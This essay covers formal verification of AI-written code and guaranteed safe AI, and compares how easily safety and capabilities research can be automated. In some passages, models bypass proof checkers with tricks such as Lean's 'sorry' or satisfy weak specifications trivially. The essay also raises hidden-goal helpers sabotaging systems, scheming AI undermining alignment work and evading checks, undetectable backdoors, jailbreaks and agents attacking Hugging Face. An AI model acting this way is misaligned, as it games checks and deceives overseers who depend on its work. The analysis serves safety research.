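Formal verification starts with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must do. Someone then writes a proof that the program meets the specification, and a proof checker checks each step and accepts or rejects the proof. Engineers can also verify a mathematical model of something larger, such as a power grid.

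Proof-writing suits an AI that nobody trusts, because the checker rejects any proof that contains a false step, whether the AI made an honest mistake or wanted to deceive someone. The checker can be very simple. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) puts its length at a few hundred lines of human-written code. People can examine those lines carefully once, and then they don't have to understand each proof or the AI that wrote it.

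### A sorting program

Suppose a researcher wants a program that puts a list of numbers in order. She writes this specification in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier:

```
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (b: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |b| ==> b[i] <= b[j]
```

The first line means that the program takes a list a and returns a list b. The second requires that no number in b is larger than any number after it. She asks an AI to write the program and the proof.

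One good program takes the numbers from a one at a time and inserts each into its proper place in b. To verify it, Dafny needs an invariant, a statement that stays true throughout, which here is "b is in order". This is true at the start because b is empty, and an empty list is in order. Each insertion keeps b in order because the program puts the new number after all the smaller ones and before all the larger ones. So b is in order when the program stops, however long a was.

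Unfortunately, a program that always returns an empty list also passes. The proof is valid, but the researcher forgot to require that b contain the numbers from a. She could add that both lists must have the same length, but then a program could return a list of zeros. This line solves the problem:

```
  ensures multiset(b) == multiset(a)
```

It means b has the same numbers as a, each the same number of times. A proof checker can't detect the specification gap, which is the difference between what a specification requires and what people want.

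Even the corrected specification leaves things out, such as the program's running time. A helper with a hidden goal could write a program that sorts every list correctly but runs extremely slowly on certain lists, stalling a larger system at a chosen moment. The proof also assumes that the hardware works. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that attackers have broken into formally verified systems through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

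### How well can AI write verified code?

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave nine language models thousands of specifications and asked for a program and a proof for each. They call this task "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a model writes potentially buggy code from an ordinary description. They used the languages Dafny, Verus (which verifies Rust programs) and Lean (which mathematicians also use).

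| Language | Best single model | At least one of the nine models |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 27% |

The last column is a realistic goal because the checker shows which of the nine answers is right. With fuzzy research, a company that asked nine models would still have to decide which one to believe.

In Dafny and Verus, an automatic solver does much of the proving, and the author adds hints such as invariants. In Lean, the author has to build more of the proof. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a later benchmark, describes the main barrier as syntax in Dafny and Verus and search in Lean. Bursuc and colleagues think another reason the models did worse in Lean is that their Lean training data was mainly mathematics rather than programs. In all three languages, the models wrote the code easily but had difficulty with the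 proof. Most tasks needed fewer than 100 lines, and success became less likely as the code got longer.

Here, a fixed program gave the model a specification with gaps to fill, ran the checker and sent back any error messages, usually allowing up to five attempts. The model chose no tools and made no plans, so it worked as something close to an oracle, not as an agent. However, developers had trained these models in the usual way, not with a method designed to keep them from having goals.

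Some answers contained tricks to bypass the checker, such as Lean's "sorry", which stands in for a missing proof. Bursuc and colleagues searched the answers for such tricks and stopped the models from editing the specifications. They also inspected a small sample of accepted answers by hand. In nearly a quarter of these, the model had proved something other than what the researchers intended, because the specification was too weak (about 9%) or poorly translated from another language (another 15%). When a Dafny specification was weak, the models gave trivial solutions, like the empty list.

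Progress has been fast. DafnyBench is an older test in which the model only has to restore missing hints in a complete program. The best score on it rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% in 2025. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cautions that this test doesn't cover repairing a bad specification or working within a large codebase. The best models in these tests are more than a year old, so today's models can probably do better.

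Much of the work in 2026 uses agents. *AxDafny* (2026) presents an agent that writes verified Dafny code, and *Vero* (2026) examines whether agents can build whole verified software projects. Researchers are also paying more attention to the specification gap. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) has agents turn an informal request into a specification, the step that went wrong in the sorting example. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes three places where verified code written by language models can fail.

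### Proofs of new mathematics

AI has been much better at proving mathematical theorems in Lean than at verifying programs in it. According to Bursuc and colleagues, a system called Seed-Prover proved 78.1% of a set of past olympiad problems in August 2025. It scored 99.6% on MiniF2F, another standard set of problems, where the record a year earlier was about 50%. Seed-Prover may revise a proof many times, but it produces only proofs, so it is closer to a non-agentic system than to a general agent.

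On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model that had attempted about 4,000 problems. OpenAI said that nearly every manuscript came from one prompt to one agent, so the manuscripts are evidence about agents. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland advised treating that claim as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results, according to Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*.

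Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's release had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. A company representative said OpenAI had released about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Proof checkers are very good at catching sign errors, so the results with Lean versions deserve much more confidence than the rest.

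Mathematicians still have to judge whether a Lean-checked result is new and important, and whether the Lean statement matches the original problem. The specification gap is usually smaller in mathematics than in software, because a famous problem is often short and experts already agree on what it means.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal verification from programs to the effects of AI on the world. They call their approach guaranteed safe AI, and it has three parts:

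- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** defines which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** provides a proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

One proposed example is an AI that screens DNA sequences before a laboratory makes them. The world model relates molecules to disease. The specification requires the AI to reject sequences that could help produce a pathogen and to accept beneficial ones. For each sequence, the AI has to verify that the risk of harmful uses stays below a set limit.

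They argue that testing alone can't provide this much assurance. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. They also point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better engineering theory later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

Any guarantee is only as good as the world model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, a proof about n steps justifies a confidence of at least

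(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 0.1%, this is 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore suggest approving an AI for a limited period, watching for signs that the world model is wrong, and keeping a trustworthy backup system ready.

They propose automating such proofs, which would otherwise take an enormous amount of expert work. The AI would know only mathematics and computer science, and could only add proven facts to a library. They call this system an agent, and it would pursue proofs over many steps, but it would have almost no affordances and would know little about the outside world. The proposal shows that an AI can be useful for verification without being able to do much else.

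### Can anyone specify harm, or model the world?

Harm has no agreed formal definition. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that the word is vague, and that a measurable substitute may stop tracking harm once an AI optimises for it. They suggest starting with narrower properties, such as proving that a DNA synthesiser can't make certain pathogens. AI could also help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) instead treats harm as a yes-or-no event and limits its probability. Its mathematics works with many definitions of harm, but someone still has to supply one.

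Critics also doubt that anyone can model the world well enough. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the objection that no complete physical model links an agent's actions to their outcomes. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty. It could also allow for a range of human behaviour without predicting what each person will do. They add that an AI could be dangerous only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate models are possible.

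That last argument seems weak. To cause harm, an AI only has to predict the results of one plan, whereas the verifier has to cover everything that might go wrong. The AI's model of the world may also be hidden in billions of weights that people can't read. Dalrymple and colleagues reply more convincingly that every safety argument relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit enough to challenge.

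Large networks are a problem too. Even a network with one hidden unit shows why. Suppose its input x is between 0 and 1, and its output is

y = x − 2 × max(0, x − 0.5)

We want to prove that y is never above 0.5. A quick method bounds each part separately. Since x is at most 1 and the second part is never positive, this shows only that y is at most 1. Proving the tighter bound needs two cases. If x is at most 0.5, the hidden unit is off and y = x. If x is larger, the unit is on and y = 1 − x. In both cases, y is at most 0.5.

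Each additional unit can double the number of cases, so a network with 300 units could have 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Good methods rule out many cases at once, but language models have far more than 300 units. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reported substantial scepticism among experts about verifying complex AI systems, even though researchers had already verified CompCert, a compiler, and seL4, the core of an operating system.

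One option is to verify what the network produces rather than the network itself. If an AI writes a firewall, the firewall is ordinary code, and a proof about it holds regardless of how the AI works. This doesn't help when a network controls a machine directly. For such cases, Ammann suggests in *Safeguarded AI* using neural certificates, learned mathematical objects that are hard to find but much easier to check.

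Suppose a controller halves the error in a room's temperature every minute. Without tracing every possible future, we can tell that an error that starts at 2 degrees will never grow beyond 2 degrees. For a complicated machine, an AI would search for a quantity that always shrinks in this way, and a small checker would confirm that it does.

*On Controllability of AI* also warns that many verification problems may be undecidable, meaning that no method can settle every case, and that formal proofs can't offer complete certainty. Both points are fair, but they count mostly against exaggerated claims about verification. Engineers can choose a design they are able to verify, so they don't need a method that works for every possible program.

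### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Ammann directs Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). The programme began in mid-2024 and should end in late 2027. Its original purpose was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work, such as helping to run energy networks, under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers" that verify its outputs.

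David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, originally planned to give £18 million to a non-profit to develop specialised AI for the work. ARIA cancelled this plan and spent more on tools for modelling and proof. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that they would soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. In May 2026, Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

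Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. There is a good precedent in an earlier American military research programme, where software that included the verified seL4 kernel withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a manned helicopter. But such proofs have traditionally taken far more work for larger systems, and ARIA hopes AI will change that.

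By December 2026, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* was inviting teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles. A separate team of testers will attack each system. This is sensible because attackers may find weaknesses the specification doesn't cover.

ARIA expects fleets of AI agents to write most of the proofs. Ammann argues that people will then have to concentrate on the specifications and assumptions, because the reliability of the result depends on them. She acknowledges that how much agents can help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are.

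A non-agentic helper could be particularly useful for reviewing specifications. The researcher with the sorting program could ask an oracle for an output that her specification allows but that she wouldn't want. If it suggested the empty list, she could see at once that this was a real gap. She could check each gap the oracle found without trusting it, but it might miss others, so finding none wouldn't prove that the specification was good.

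### Which safety problems can researchers state precisely?

Proof-writing AI can raise a_s most on problems where researchers already know what they want to prove, which include some safety problems but not the central ones.

| Problem | What a proof could establish | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting the computers that run an AI | Nobody can log in without the right credentials | Whether someone steals the credentials |
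| Limiting AI chips | A chip stops working after a set date | Whether people use other chips |
| Controlling a machine with a small network | The machine stays within safe limits, according to a model of it | Whether the model is accurate |
| Training a safe Predictor | P(dangerous) ≤ C × R | Whether C and R are small |
| Ruling out scheming | Nothing yet, without an agreed formal definition | The whole problem |

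The first two rows are mainly about security. They matter because an AI company needs to keep thieves and its own systems from misusing its models, but they don't make any model honest.

Bengio and colleagues' theorem about the Predictor is an example of alignment theory, the attempt to state and prove general facts about when AI systems behave as intended. An AI could check the theorem and look for stronger versions, but it couldn't prove from mathematics alone that the theorem's assumptions fit a real network. ARIA has also funded alignment theory. Its *Funded projects* lists Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning-theoretic AI safety, now closed, among many projects on how to model and specify complex systems.

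Complexity theory, the study of how much computation different problems require, offers more precise questions, and some of its results concern safety directly. Dalrymple and colleagues cite work showing that someone could plant a backdoor in a model and make the backdoor cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger. Safety researchers can use such a result to avoid relying on a test that can't work. Ammann cites research on models that prove the correctness of their own answers, which could let people rely on an answer without trusting the model.

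AI may already be able to do complexity theory at a very high level. OpenAI's release includes a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain puzzles. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reported that mathematicians had not confirmed it. Even if the proof is correct, the model started from a conjecture that people had stated long before. Alignment researchers are still looking for the right definitions of honesty and scheming, and they can't use a proof checker to test whether a definition is right.

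## Is safety research harder to automate than capabilities research?

On average, safety research seems harder to check than capabilities research, and AI can take over a kind of work faster when people can tell whether it did the work well. A proof checker lets people use an AI's mathematics without trusting the AI, but most research has no such check. Still, some safety work is easier to automate than some capabilities work, and safety research needs less computing power. The figures companies have published don't settle which field gains more from AI.

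### Three ways to check research

Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, sorts research into three kinds according to how people check it.

| Kind of research | How people check it | Capabilities example | Safety example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number-go-up | See whether a measurement improved | Predicting internet text more accurately | Making a model cheat less often on coding tasks |
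| Normal science | Use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Finding out why a training method works | Finding out when a model fakes good behaviour during training |
| Conceptual research | Think and argue about it | Judging an overall plan for building AGI | Judging what evidence would justify trusting a superintelligent AI |

Developers who can check an AI's work can train it on the results or keep adjusting it until it does well. Otherwise, the AI may learn to appeal to reviewers' biases or cheat on the test, or reviewers may be unable to judge its work.

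Carlsmith thinks people have a good record of judging normal science, because experiments rule out bad theories and experts usually agree on whether a piece of mathematics is right. Progress tends to be slower where experiments are difficult, as in neuroscience and economics. He counts much of alignment research as normal science, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is less optimistic about the conceptual part, since philosophers and futurists have a much weaker record of reaching agreement.

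Capabilities researchers also have to choose experiments and interpret results, and models already cheat on the coding tasks that make up much of their work. Companies therefore have a strong commercial reason to get better at checking fuzzy work, and alignment researchers could use the same methods. Carlsmith takes some comfort from this but points out that the methods may arrive too late. A company might automate capabilities research first and turn to sciences such as biology only when little time is left. Or AI might become good at fuzzy work only after so much training on easily checked tasks that it is far more powerful and more likely to scheme. Mistakes can also do more harm in safety research. Developers can try again after a failed training run, but they may not get a second chance after relying on a flawed safety argument.

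He proposes automating the experimental part of alignment research first, then using that automated work to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers who can grade physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not 3, could train an AI on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some reason to trust its answers at level 3. A scheming AI could defeat this method by behaving well only where people can check.

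People also judge work by who produced it. A manager may be able to catch an employee's accidental bugs but not bugs he hid on purpose, so her review is good enough only if she has reason to think he hid none. Safety researchers would have reason to think the same of a trustworthy non-agentic AI, although they could still miss its accidental errors.

### When the decisive test is a catastrophe

In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, Charlie Griffin argues that alignment and capabilities research differ in how safely researchers can learn from results. The most direct tests are often the most dangerous. For example, testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe, but the result may not hold for people. Giving the drug to patients is more informative, but they may die before researchers learn that it has failed.

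Griffin thinks that developers doing capabilities research can get fairly direct feedback fairly safely. A document about company culture is hard to judge by reading it, but a company can adopt it and see whether profits rise. Similarly, a research idea may be hard to judge on paper, but developers can eventually see whether it improves benchmark scores. The feedback may be slow, and failures may cost money or lead to lawsuits, but the company can usually try again. Griffin adds that the AI developers build using this feedback may still be unsafe.

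The equivalent test in alignment would be to release a superintelligent AI that might be misaligned, see whether it causes a catastrophe, and then correct it. Since nobody could count on surviving to do that, researchers have to use indirect tests, which an AI could learn to pass without doing good research.

The quality of feedback matters more when AI can generate many ideas. In a made-up example, an AI proposes 100 research ideas and researchers choose the one that scores highest on a test. The ideas' true quality and their test scores both follow a bell curve. If the correlation between quality and score is 0.9, as it might be for a good benchmark, the chosen idea is on average 2.3 standard deviations better than a typical one. If the correlation is 0.3, as it might be for a weak test of alignment, the chosen idea is on average only 0.75 standard deviations better. With 10,000 ideas instead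 of 100, the first figure rises by 1.2 and the second by only 0.4, so a hundred times as much AI labour adds three times as much where the test is good.

One crux for Griffin is whether alignment has any tasks with reasonably safe and direct feedback. Tasks that use planted behaviours, like the secret words in Taboo, are one candidate because they can be tested directly and harmlessly, but the results may not hold for motives that develop on their own or for much more capable models. Griffin warns that if capabilities researchers keep their advantage in feedback while AI improves itself, automated alignment could fail even if alignment is solvable in principle.

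A non-agentic helper wouldn't remove this difficulty. A Predictor's training data would contain no case of a superintelligent AI with a real chance to take over, so any forecast about such an AI would be an extrapolation.

### A forecast for ten areas of research

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast posted on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, compares five areas of safety research with five areas of capabilities research. It estimates the order in which they would reach a tenfold speed-up, but not the dates. It scores each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with 10 the most favourable to automation, and takes a weighted average.

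| Safety area | Score | Capabilities area | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment theory | 4.04 | Pretraining algorithms | 5.37 |
| Scalable oversight | 4.76 | Post-training | 6.21 |
| Interpretability | 5.53 | Data generation | 6.22 |
| AI control | 5.78 | Training and running efficiency | 7.09 |
| Dangerous capability tests | 5.93 | Agent scaffolding | 7.35 |
| **Average** | **5.21** | **Average** | **6.45** |

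Scalable oversight uses AI to help people check AI's work. AI control aims to limit the damage a model can do even if it is scheming. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and post-training is everything developers do to the model afterwards. Agent scaffolding is the software that turns a model into an agent.

In the forecast, three of the safety areas score higher than pretraining, so some safety research ranks ahead of some capabilities research. But agent scaffolding scores highest, 2.14 points above the safety average. The forecast is therefore especially discouraging for anyone who hopes to speed up safety research more than the development of agents.

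These scores are judgements from a project that took the author about a week. He skimmed papers and read AI-written reports on the daily work in each area before rating it. For data availability he also counted papers on Google Scholar, and for insight he had Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, rate ten papers per area. He then asked Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT for their own ratings and combined them with his, which counted for 62.5% of each score. He chose the weights himself and warns that the conclusions are sensitive to them.

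### Where the gap comes from

The two averages differ by 1.24 points. The weights add up to 8.6, so each factor contributes

weight × (capabilities average − safety average) / 8.6

For feedback, this is 2.5 × (7.50 − 3.43) / 8.6 = 1.18. The same calculation gives the other contributions.

| Factor | Weight | Safety average | Capabilities average | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback | 2.5 | 3.43 | 7.50 | +1.18 |
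| More engineering than insight | 1.5 | 4.94 | 7.09 | +0.38 |
| Little risk from scheming | 0.4 | 1.20 | 8.60 | +0.34 |
| Company incentive | 0.5 | 3.95 | 9.13 | +0.30 |
| Available data | 0.2 | 3.25 | 6.80 | +0.08 |
| Short tasks | 1.0 | 5.52 | 5.57 | +0.01 |
| Little need for computing power | 2.5 | 8.07 | 4.45 | −1.05 |

Feedback accounts for nearly all of the net gap. If both fields had equally clear feedback, the gap would be only 0.06, because safety research needs less computing power, which would almost cancel the other factors. With the other weights unchanged, the averages would be equal if the weight on computing power rose from 2.5 to about 5.4, more than twice the weight on feedback.

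The scheming scores differ so much because a scheming AI would have more reason to sabotage alignment research than capabilities research. A trustworthy non-agentic helper would have no such motive, so the two fields should get equal scores on this factor, which would reduce the gap from 1.24 to 0.90. The author told a reader that he had halved the weight on scheming because he wasn't sure it would be a problem. At full weight, the gap would be 1.51, and a trustworthy helper would reduce it to 0.86. On these scores, removing the risk of scheming would narrow the gap noticeably, but most of it would remain.

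A weighted average also lets a strength in one factor offset a severe weakness in another. Alignment theory scores only 1.38 for feedback and 1.50 for engineering, but its minimal need for computing power supplies 72% of its weighted total. Plentiful labour is little use if nobody can tell whether it is making progress. A geometric average, which multiplies the scores together and so penalises very low ones more heavily, cuts alignment theory's score from 4.04 to about 2.7 and widens the overall gap to about 1.6.

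### Computing power and labour

The strongest reason to expect safety research to speed up more is that AI can increase the supply of research labour much more easily than the supply of computer chips. If a training experiment occupies thousands of chips for two weeks, an AI that writes the code in an hour only lets researchers join the queue for chips sooner. Alignment theorists mostly need time to think, so extra labour would speed up their work more.

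A simple formula shows how much this could matter. If AI makes a field's labour L times faster and its computing power stays the same, the field might speed up by

L^γ

where γ is 1 if labour is all that matters and 0 if extra labour adds nothing.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that labour five times as fast would double the overall pace of AI progress, which implies that γ is about 0.43. Anthropic had estimated that doubling the pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it was seeing. Redwood's author took that to mean labour about 40 times as fast, and thought that such a speedup would much more than double the pace. With γ at 0.43, labour 40 times as fast would make progress nearly five times as fast.

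OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough check on the Redwood guess. It reports what OpenAI's researchers said they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power. If those two losses are equally bad, and doubling both people and chips would double output, then 0.6^γ = 0.7^(1 − γ), and γ is about 0.41. That is close to Redwood's 0.43, but answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence, and OpenAI's researchers include its safety staff.

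Safety research presumably has a higher γ. If it were 0.8 (a made-up figure), labour five times as fast would give a_s = 3.6, compared with a_c = 2. Even if AI made safety researchers' labour only 2.4 times as fast, they would keep pace with capabilities researchers. To finish in time in the earlier race, where safety research needed a_s = 3 against a_c = 2, they would need labour about four times as fast. So safety researchers could still finish in time if AI helped them somewhat less than it helped capabilities researchers, but not if weak feedback makes most of the extra work worthless.

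The advantage also depends on computing power limiting capabilities research. METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, investigated how much Anthropic's AI speeds up its own development. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck in computing power, data or algorithms that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But METR was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and Anthropic removed most of the strongest evidence from the public version.

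OpenAI still expects that computing power could become more of a limit as other bottlenecks shrink, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). AI can also reduce the need for computing power by designing experiments that use less of it or by making training more efficient. In the forecast, efficiency is the second-easiest area to speed up, so early gains could free up chips for the rest of capabilities research.

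### Longer tasks, slower feedback

A reader of the forecast thought that feedback would get worse in capabilities research too. Developers can test whether a new training method has improved an AI by giving the AI difficult tasks. But once AI can do most tasks that take a week, a test hard enough to be informative takes a week or more. Developers can run many tests at once, but if each design depends on the last result, they can complete only 52 rounds a year with week-long tests and 12 with month-long tests, compared with 365 with day-long tests.

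Developers would then have to make the tests faster or find a cheap substitute. Efficiency work doesn't have this problem because it changes only the cost and leaves the AI's abilities the same. Pretraining doesn't either, because developers can measure how well the model predicts text. The other three areas in the forecast, post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding, are the closest to building agents. If the feedback scores for these three fell to the safety average, the overall gap would shrink from 1.24 to 0.62, or to 0.28 with a trustworthy helper.

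The reader expected safety research to suffer less, because safety researchers already rely on indirect tests, many of which take only minutes or hours.

Griffin is more pessimistic because he asks whether those tests are any good. Both points can be true. An AI could run an honesty test thousands of times a day and quickly improve the score, even if the score didn't show what a superintelligent AI would do with real power. Safety research would then appear to be keeping up, but a_s should count only progress on the real problem.

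### Is safety research just engineering?

Some people deny that alignment is a separate kind of research. The economics blogger Nicholas Decker regards it as capabilities research that fixes particular bugs, much as engineers make aviation safer by finding metal fatigue and then inspecting for it. He doesn't expect anyone to find a deep theory of alignment or to learn much without working on the actual systems. If he is right, a_s and a_c should rise roughly together, and trying to raise one more than the other makes little sense.

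Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell* replies with a story in which slow, dim demons enslave Decker. They beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, so he learns to do neither. They then plan to make millions of copies of him and his friends and give the copies superhuman strength, and he asks why they aren't afraid of a revolt. The demons have corrected every fault they have seen, but he behaves well because he is weak and closely watched, so his good behaviour is weak evidence of how he will act once he is strong and no longer closely watched.

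The aviation comparison also leaves out how much the industry has learned from crashes. After a crash, investigators can study the wreckage and airlines can fix the other planes. Decker points out that engineers also test aircraft before flight, but those tests are trustworthy partly because decades of real flights have shown which ones predict failures. Alignment researchers have a similar record for today's chatbots, whose failures are mostly survivable, but they have none for superintelligent AI.

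Decker's description fits much of current safety work. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports that AI has already automated some parts of alignment research. The forecast also gives tests of dangerous capabilities a high score for engineering (7.56), above its scores for pretraining and post-training.

Another reader of the forecast suggested also considering whether a large quantity of mediocre work is useful. A large number of mediocre ideas for pretraining is of little use. But researchers in AI control can learn from thousands of examples in which an AI tries to hide a backdoor in code, even if most would fool only an amateur. The author agreed that this favours AI control and tests of dangerous capabilities, though he thought it helped data generation too.

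Capabilities research may also need more insight than the forecast assumes. A commenter pointed to the invention of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and to OpenAI's early experiments in making models much larger, both of which depended on taste as much as on engineering. The author had been thinking mainly about improvements to current language models, and accepted that his forecast would matter much less if AGI came from a different approach.

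### What companies have measured

Measuring a_c is easier than measuring a_s because capabilities research has more metrics. METR estimated that by October 2026, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It attributed most of the acceleration, but probably not all, to AI. If AI accounts for at least half of the extra speed, Anthropic would be moving at no more than 1.5 times the old pace without it, so a_c is between 1.3 and 2. Anthropic's staff said that AI sped them up mainly by assisting people and less by working fully autonomously. METR's estimate relies on benchmark scores, and no similar index measures progress toward ruling out scheming.

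Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, published in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, grades work from AL0, where AI isn't involved, to AL5, where AI does everything without a person. At AL4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, which includes close collaboration with people, and none was at AL5.

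To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the most detailed level, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude investigated how people and AI had done the work, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. The 26% is a single figure for all the company's AI research and development, so it can't show whether safety research is more or less automated than the rest. Someone with access to the data could find out by labelling each category as safety or capabilities work. Outside evaluators might be able to do this, since Anthropic plans to give them access to its internal data.

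In one week of July, safety work at Anthropic received about 6% of the computing power for AI research and development, and about 12% of the computing power for research driven by AI. If the computing power for AI-driven research is included in the first total, AI-driven work made up about twice as large a share of safety's computing power as of everything else's. This could mean that safety researchers use AI more heavily, or only that training large models takes up most of the capabilities side's chips and leaves a smaller share for AI-driven work. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less computing power than training frontier models, so these shares don't measure how much effort it puts into safety.

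OpenAI publishes more detail on what its agents can do, but mostly by type of task. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that the agents completed by themselves rose from 23% to 46%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the software that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* groups the tasks more broadly and gives success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. Safety and capabilities researchers do all three kinds of work. The rates also depend on which tasks people choose to give the agents, and a non-agentic system might have quite different strengths.

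The only direct comparison of the fields comes from OpenAI researchers' accounts of who came up with the main ideas behind two recent models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. According to a Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), safety and post-training researchers credited people with all of the core ideas. Pretraining researchers said they had developed some of theirs together with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had suggested important ideas. This fits the view that AI contributes more where there is a clear number to improve, but the evidence is a handful of recollections, and post-training researchers, who do capabilities work, gave the same answer as safety researchers.

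The same report found that researchers' documented working time on safety and alignment grew 77% between January and September, the largest absolute increase of any major research area. OpenAI attributes this to new hires and staff who moved from other work, especially after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The added staff should produce more safety research, but that increase would not be the result of AI speeding up the work.

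*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) warns that existing data, mainly benchmark scores, may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety. The paper proposes new measures of automation and its effects. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), makes the related complaint that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release.

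OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has seen much more of that evidence than outsiders have. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he expects AI to help with alignment and monitoring, but probably not fast enough to match how much pretraining could accelerate. He thinks AI-driven research could produce an avalanche of fundamental pretraining advances as soon as 2027. This casts doubt on the forecast's low score for pretraining, but not on its view that capabilities research will speed up first.

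Pretraining has an unusually good measure of progress. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki tracks how well each model predicts text it hasn't seen. The error, on a logarithmic scale, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and has since fallen below 0.8. An AI can try a change to the training method and see whether the error falls. But Pachocki stresses that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at each level, so safety researchers can't use this measure to predict what the next model will be able to do.

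## How much speed is lost by not using agents?

Most of the evidence that AI speeds up research comes from agents, so a safety researcher who uses only tool AI gives up some of that speed. She loses the most on coding and on experiments with a clear score, which agents can run by the hundred. Agents have saved much less time on work that depends on judgement, and people may have to spend part of the time they save checking the agents' work.

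### The argument that agents will win

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which act will outperform systems which only advise. One reason is that a tool has to wait for a person. He cites Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one step of a process helps less as the other steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half of the time a trading system needs for each decision, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the system's speed. In chess matches between teams that each combined people and programs, the people at first chose most of the moves. By about 2007, teams increasingly lost because a person had made a mistake, sometimes just a wrong click. Gwern also expects customers to prefer results to advice, since drivers, for example, want directions only so that they can arrive.

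Gwern thinks agents will also be better at answering questions, because they can choose what to compute and what to learn from. Suppose a researcher wants to find the point in a 1,000-message conversation where a model starts breaking its safety rules. Testing every length in order could take 1,000 tests, but if she uses each result to choose the next test, she can halve the range each time and needs only ten. One of Gwern's examples is AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. It first learned to predict human players' moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself, which let it explore positions that weren't in its human examples.

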